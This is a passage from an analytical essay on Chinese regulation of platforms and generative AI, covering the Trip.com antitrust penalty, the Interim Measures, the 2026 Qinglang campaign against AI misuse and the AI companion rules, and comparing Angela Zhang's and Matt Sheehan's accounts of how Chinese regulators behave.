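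Interviews with 18 people suggest that a short deadline encourages engineers to satisfy the reviewer, which is not always the same as protecting users' data. The interviews cannot establish whether apps stayed compliant after a campaign ended. That would require testing the same apps before, during and long after a review.

Exclusive dealing provides more direct evidence that compliance was incomplete. SAMR later found that Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, had been abusing its dominance since 2020, which means the abuse continued throughout the crackdown, including the months when SAMR was fining Alibaba and Meituan over exclusivity. Trip.com was less blatant than those companies. It gave a "special" label and the most prominent placement to hotels that sold rooms online only through Trip.com.

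Closer supervision of one company seems to have worked better with Huolala, which matches truck drivers with customers. According to 陈, SAMR oversaw changes that stopped the company from using algorithms to push down haulage rates. Huolala's average commission fell from about 11 per cent to 9 per cent, which SAMR expects to save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. These are the regulator's own figures, and they are too recent to show whether the change will last.

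### Has routine enforcement replaced campaigns?

The Trip.com case is the best test so far. SAMR received many complaints from hotels during 2025. *让平台经济规范向好* (戴, 程 and 王, 2026) reports that local regulators summoned the company in Guizhou province that August and in the city of Zhengzhou in September. SAMR opened a formal investigation in January 2026 and announced its decision on 25 July. The investigation took six months, slightly longer than Alibaba's, but the wait between the complaints and the investigation was far shorter than in Alibaba's case.

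SAMR's reasoning also went further than in 2021. Besides the exclusive deals, the regulator objected to Trip.com's rule that hotels selling on several platforms give it the lowest price on the internet. Hotels with a "gold" label had to undercut their own prices elsewhere by 20 yuan or at least 5 per cent. Trip.com monitored rival sites, used software to lower a hotel's price if it was too high, and punished hotels that resisted by showing them to fewer customers or taking money from their deposits.

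A legal scholar explains in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) why Trip.com's lowest-price guarantee was harmful. Hotels had to match or beat on Trip.com any price they offered on a rival platform. If a rival charged them a lower commission, they therefore could not pass the saving on to guests there, and the rival could not win customers by being cheaper. The case was the first in which China's antitrust authorities punished such a clause as an abuse in its own right.

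SAMR confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains from Trip.com and fined it 3.521 billion, for a total of 5.179 billion. That is less than a third of what Alibaba paid, but Trip.com is much smaller. Its fine was 7.5 per cent of its annual sales in China, against 4 per cent for Alibaba and 3 per cent for Meituan. SAMR also made it refund hotels about 122 million yuan in deposits.

Alibaba had waived its right to a hearing. In the Trip.com case, SAMR said it listened to the company's views several times, according to the announcement in 第一财经's *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026). Trip.com accepted the decision the day it came out and soon published 19 corrective measures, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). In both cases, the company accepted the decision before any court had examined the regulator's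 reasoning.

Trip.com's share price suggests what uncertainty costs investors. Its Hong Kong shares fell from more than HK$600 at the start of the year to HK$342.60 on the eve of the antitrust decision, as Wency Chen (2026) reported in *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*. Once investors learned that the penalty was close to what they had expected, the shares had their biggest rise in about a year, according to 황 (2026), in *트립닷컴, 반독점 조사 결과 나오자 1년래 최대 상승*. Investors apparently found a heavy fine easier to accept than an open investigation, although other news may have contributed to the earlier fall. In 2021 the end of one case brought less relief, because investors had reason to expect another against a different company.

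A lawyer quoted by China Daily sees the case as a sign that antitrust enforcement has become more routine, and Xinhua presents it the same way. Both outlets belong to the state, which wants investors to believe this. But the sequence of complaints, local warnings, a formal case and a reasoned decision supports that interpretation.

But the case came during what looks very much like a campaign against "involution", the official term for competition so destructive that everyone ends up worse off. In February 2026 SAMR summoned seven platform companies over their promotions, according to CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026). On 23 March Beijing's market regulator and other agencies summoned 12 platforms and publicised the first violations from what Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) calls a comprehensive crackdown.

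In April SAMR took 3.597 billion yuan from seven platforms that had let unlicensed food sellers operate, and personally penalised their legal representatives and food safety directors. 陈 reports that SAMR launched 16 special operations in the first half of the year, with 39 expected results. Regulators are now working against price wars, which is odd only five years after they set out to make the platforms compete harder. The merchants' complaint that platforms dictate their terms is much the same in both periods, though.

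Investors noticed the resemblance to 2021. Zhu Tian, an economist at the China Europe International Business School, insisted that the new wave was not a crackdown but conceded to Frank Chen (2026), in *‘Not a crackdown’*, that memories of 2021 made fresh worries understandable. The Low Down had also argued at the start of the year that talk of a repeat was overstated. The penalties so far support this view. The food safety and Trip.com cases together cost companies about 8.8 billion yuan, roughly two-fifths of what Alibaba and Meituan paid in 2021, and regulators have done nothing comparable to halting Ant's listing or removing Didi's app.

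Later measures still mix the two styles. Before the Singles' Day sales in November 2026, SAMR sent the main platforms a compliance notice telling them, among other things, to check for sellers who raised prices just before discounting them, according to 每经网's *市场监管总局发布合规提示 规范“双十一”网络集中促销经营活动* (2026). It had issued a similar notice before the June sales. Such guidance is among the least campaign-like forms of Chinese platform regulation because it comes on a predictable date and before any violation.

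*市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (袁, 2026) sets out the antitrust plans for the years to 2030 that SAMR described on 2 December. To strengthen deterrence, SAMR promised more special operations and more publicity for major cases. It also promised regular monitoring of high-risk industries, and rules that would impose the same penalty for the same violation in the same circumstances. Such rules would address one of the oldest complaints about campaigns, and could also help companies understand why Trip.com's fine was so much larger, relative to its sales, than Alibaba's.

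## Is generative AI following the same course?

Angela Zhang thinks generative AI could be following the same course, at a much earlier stage. In an interview with the commentary site Project Syndicate, republished by The Strategist, she warns that a lenient approach to AI now could lead to a regulatory crisis later. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), however, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

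### Strict about content, lenient about the rest

Writing in early 2024, Zhang accepts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China regulated AI early. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio) in late 2022. The Interim Measures, which cover generative AI services offered to the public, took effect on 15 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Between those two dates, the authorities told Tencent and Ant not to give their users access to ChatGPT.

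Zhang argues that these rules are strict mainly about what AI systems tell the public, because the party fears losing control of public discussion. She finds little pressure to regulate most other risks. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has a stake in their growth. American export controls on advanced chips made the leadership even keener to help the industry. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened social stability. In a summary of the article, Zhang adds that the 2020–2022 crackdown also restrained regulators, because it had shown how badly markets could react.

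In her view, the Interim Measures signalled to investors, regulators and judges that the leadership wanted the industry to grow. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that a law can change people's behaviour without punishing anyone, by shaping what they expect and helping them coordinate. Much of the text repeats existing law. For example, it forbids companies to infringe intellectual property when training models, but does not define infringement. But it also encourages shared training data, efficient use of computing power, and cooperation between companies and universities.

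Judges seem to have understood that the government wants to encourage AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with an image generator could be copyrighted, and the presiding judge later said this would encourage people to use AI creatively.

### How the Interim Measures became softer

The best evidence for Zhang's account is the difference between the draft the CAC published in April 2023 and the final text three months later.

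| Issue | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output and training data | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate steps towards it |
| Illegal output | Providers must adjust the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end the service | Providers may choose a warning or limit some functions |
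| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Issuing bodies | The CAC alone | The CAC and six others |

The change in issuing bodies helps explain the other changes. The issuing bodies included the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency, and the ministries for science and industry, all of which promote AI. Companies and scholars pushed in the same direction. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that academics held roundtables and proposed specific changes to the draft, while Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar ones. Alibaba and Tencent had weakened the 2018 e-commerce law in much the same way.

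The final text also explicitly exempts systems that companies, universities and laboratories do not offer to the public. This exemption may have shaped the industry. Sheehan reports that, after looking at the testing requirements for public services, some companies turned to industrial applications, where the Interim Measures mostly do not apply.

Even services offered to the public need prior approval only if they could influence public opinion. The CAC approved the first 11 companies two weeks after the rules took effect, and had approved more than 40 models by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies no longer had to wait for a licence and could instead register their security assessment with a local CAC office.

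That last point rests on a handful of interviews, but later figures are consistent with it. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Faster approval does not necessarily mean laxer regulation. According to Sheehan, developers must test a model before release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and it must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials had become more confident in companies' ability to control their models. Officials may also have decided that a chatbot is less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user rather than the millions who see a viral post.

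Zhang's case is therefore stronger for risks other than content. She points out that the security assessments focus on controlling information, and that China left ethics reviews largely to the institutions doing the research. Citing the consultancy Concordia AI, she reports that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. She expects the government to act decisively once a danger is obvious, but thinks it may by then be too late to reverse the damage.

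### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

In April 2026 the CAC launched a campaign in the Qinglang ("clear and bright") series. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) describes the series as an annual effort to clean up the internet, so the campaign may not be the start of the correction Zhang predicted.

The first phase mostly targeted the people who build and distribute AI products. Inspectors looked for unregistered models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material, and data poisoning, which means planting bad material in the data that AI systems use. Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* reports that by 6 July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and 26,000 accounts, and had removed over six million pieces of content. They also took down nine open-source datasets, according to 王.

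The second phase turned to what people do with AI, including spreading false information, impersonating others, harming minors and running fake accounts to sway opinion. Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) reports that by 2 September the authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, but only about 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC publicised cases that included vulgar AI remakes of classic works and what it called "digital slop".

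This is campaign-style enforcement, with a limited period, chosen targets and published examples. But the leading companies were in a very different position than in 2021. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened checks on their chatbots' training data and output. Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers rechecked apps already in their stores. In effect, the CAC used the big companies as its inspectors. The official accounts of the two phases mention no penalty on a leading developer comparable to Alibaba's fine or the removal of Didi's app.

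The timing of enforcement is also more predictable. The tech crackdown shocked investors because it reversed years of official tolerance within weeks. A company that has been through several Qinglang campaigns can expect another, even if it cannot know what it will cover.

The campaign also provides little evidence about whether Zhang is right. She never claimed that China was lenient about online content, and most of the second phase concerned content. The first phase is more relevant, because it dealt partly with companies that had ignored registration rules dating from 2023. If the CAC had enforced those rules steadily, it should have found fewer offenders. That looks like a small regulatory lag, although the CAC has not published how many of the 14,000 products were unregistered. The totals are also little evidence of success, because six million deletions could be a large or a tiny share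 of the illegal material online, and some of the deleted material may have come back.

### Rules that arrived before a scandal

Two sets of rules seem to contradict a simple version of Zhang's model, in which regulators wait for a domestic crisis before they tighten control.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). With the Interim Measures, companies had waited several months for the document that explained how to test their models. The quicker arrival of the labeling standard is evidence that regulators had become better at their job, but it is weak evidence against a lag, because the deepfake rules already required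 some labels and the party has always taken the risk of false content seriously.

The rules on AI companions are a better test, because they deal with addiction, emotional dependence and suicide. A Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, and the CAC published draft rules that December. At that point China had not had a scandal like those in the United States. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited an American case instead, in which a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide.

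Regulators were also acting against a growing business. Just Security cites industry estimates that the Chinese market for intelligent companions reached 50 billion yuan in 2025, and a prediction that it could exceed 120 billion by 2027.

The draft would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. Companies would also have needed each user's separate consent before training models on that user's chats. Singer and Sheehan thought the consent requirement would seriously hurt the companies, almost all of which train on such data, and expected the CAC to soften or drop it.

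The CAC and four other departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). As in 2023, the final rules were narrower than the draft. The CAC's draft covered human-like services that interact emotionally with people, which could have included almost any chatbot. The final text, in the law firm City-Yuwa's translation, applies only where the emotional interaction is continuous. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives customer service bots as an example of services the rules don't cover.

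Companies still reacted strongly. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their user-created agents on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so in June. Doubao's users could move to another ByteDance app but could not take their chat memories with them. So even a rule with three months' notice can lead companies to drop a product and users to lose something they valued. But the notice spared them the uncertainty that Didi's investors faced when the CAC acted two days after the listing.

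There had been some warning at home, however. In 2023, according to Dao Insights, app stores removed Glow, a companion app from the developer MiniMax, after complaints about sexually suggestive content. The Interim Measures of that year included a vague call to combat addiction, but Singer and Sheehan found no follow-up enforcement. Regulators therefore took almost three years to address a problem they had already identified. They acted without a domestic disaster, apparently prompted by foreign scandals instead. Learning from foreign cases is probably easier with chatbots than it was with Ant's lending, because the chatbots in American lawsuits are much like those on sale in China.

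It also helped that the government already had tools from years of restricting children's gaming. Regulators might take longer to address a danger with no such precedent. But they have begun to fill one of the gaps that Zhang identified in 2024. In April 2026, ten departments issued measures on ethics reviews for AI. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe these measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. Draft rules on digital humans and standards for humanoid robots appeared in the same few weeks.

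### The long wait for an AI law

All of these are departmental rules and standards, and China still has no national AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which would presumably cover much more than the content of their answers.

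The government has been promising an AI law since 2023, when the State Council put one on its legislative plan. Zhang warned at the time that drafting could take years. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found no official draft. The State Council listed the legislation again in May 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), and the planning agency had already promised in July to speed up the work.

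The November announcement is weak evidence that a crackdown is coming. It came from an agency whose main concern is growth, and at the same press conference officials promised to spread AI across more industries by 2030, as China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports. A national law could make a crackdown less likely if it settled which agency is responsible for what. On Zhang's theory, it would also be a more credible signal than the Interim Measures, because a law needs the agreement of more institutions and is harder to reverse. Nobody outside the government has seen the text, so it is unclear whether that signal would favour growth or control.

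### A crackdown still to come, or regulators who have learned?

If Zhang is right, the present calm will end when AI causes harm too serious to ignore. If regulators then behaved as they did in 2020, several agencies would act at once, some outside their usual field, and punish leading developers under rules still in draft. They would later ease off, perhaps when investment fell.

On Sheehan's account, by contrast, China will keep adding rules and companies will complain about some of them, but there should be no sudden reversal. Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They write a narrow rule for one problem, reuse the tools of earlier rules, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help to shape. The CAC had only a crude understanding of algorithms when it began meeting companies about them in 2022. Sheehan says its enforcement has become far more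 streamlined and reasonable after years of designing tests and reviewing results with the companies.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit Sheehan's account better than Zhang's. Regulators published drafts, narrowed at least one of them, gave notice and left the leading developers in business. But Zhang's model could still hold, because it also includes a long quiet phase. The authorities left the platforms largely alone for most of a decade, and the Interim Measures are only three years old.

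Sheehan's point about learning also answers only part of Zhang's argument, because it concerns what regulators know about companies, and Zhang is mainly worried about what regulators tell the leaders. SAMR and its predecessor knew about Alibaba's exclusive deals for years before the leadership's priorities changed. Better-informed officials at the CAC could also stay silent if speaking up meant slowing an industry the leaders want to grow.

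The leaders can hardly claim to be unaware of AI's risks, though. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Xi told a Politburo study session that the technology could bring unprecedented risks. If the government responds late to a serious danger, the more likely reason is that it preferred growth, as it probably did with Alibaba.

In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Scott Singer offer a third forecast, which is closer to Zhang's than to the one Sheehan's later article suggests. They argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with leaders tightening control when they feel confident about both technology and the economy, and relaxing it when they feel weak. ChatGPT and the economic slump of 2022 led them to relax control. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 restored their confidence in technology, but the economy remained weak, which gave them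 reasons both to tighten control and to relax it. Sheehan and Singer expected tighter control if the economy improved, and thought international tension or unrest at home could also lead to it.

The dates don't entirely fit this account. It links the tech crackdown to strong growth, but the 8.4 per cent it cites is for 2021, and the authorities stopped Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew by 2.3 per cent. The events of 2026 are also hard to explain. Sheehan wrote in June that American companies had regained some of their lead over the past year, which on this account should have made Beijing more lenient. Instead, regulators issued the companion rules and ran the Qinglang campaign. Perhaps Chinese leaders saw the race differently, or didn't need much confidence to take such modest measures.

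The paper also describes a kind of control that operates outside both formal rules and enforcement campaigns. After DeepSeek's success, provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. The state can therefore severely restrict a leading AI company without fining it or announcing anything, and someone watching only for another case like Alibaba's would not notice.

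A repeat of 2020–2022 across the whole AI industry seems unlikely for now. The leadership sees AI as one of the advanced technologies it wanted investment to move into, and the last crackdown largely spared such fields. Consumer products are more exposed, especially those popular with children. The greatest uncertainty is about the systems that the Interim Measures exempt, because regulators see less of them and have less practice supervising them. If one of these systems were involved in a large fraud or a serious accident, Sheehan's account would suggest a new rule and a technical standard within a year or so, while Zhang's would suggest a rush of penalties from agencies that had shown little interest before.
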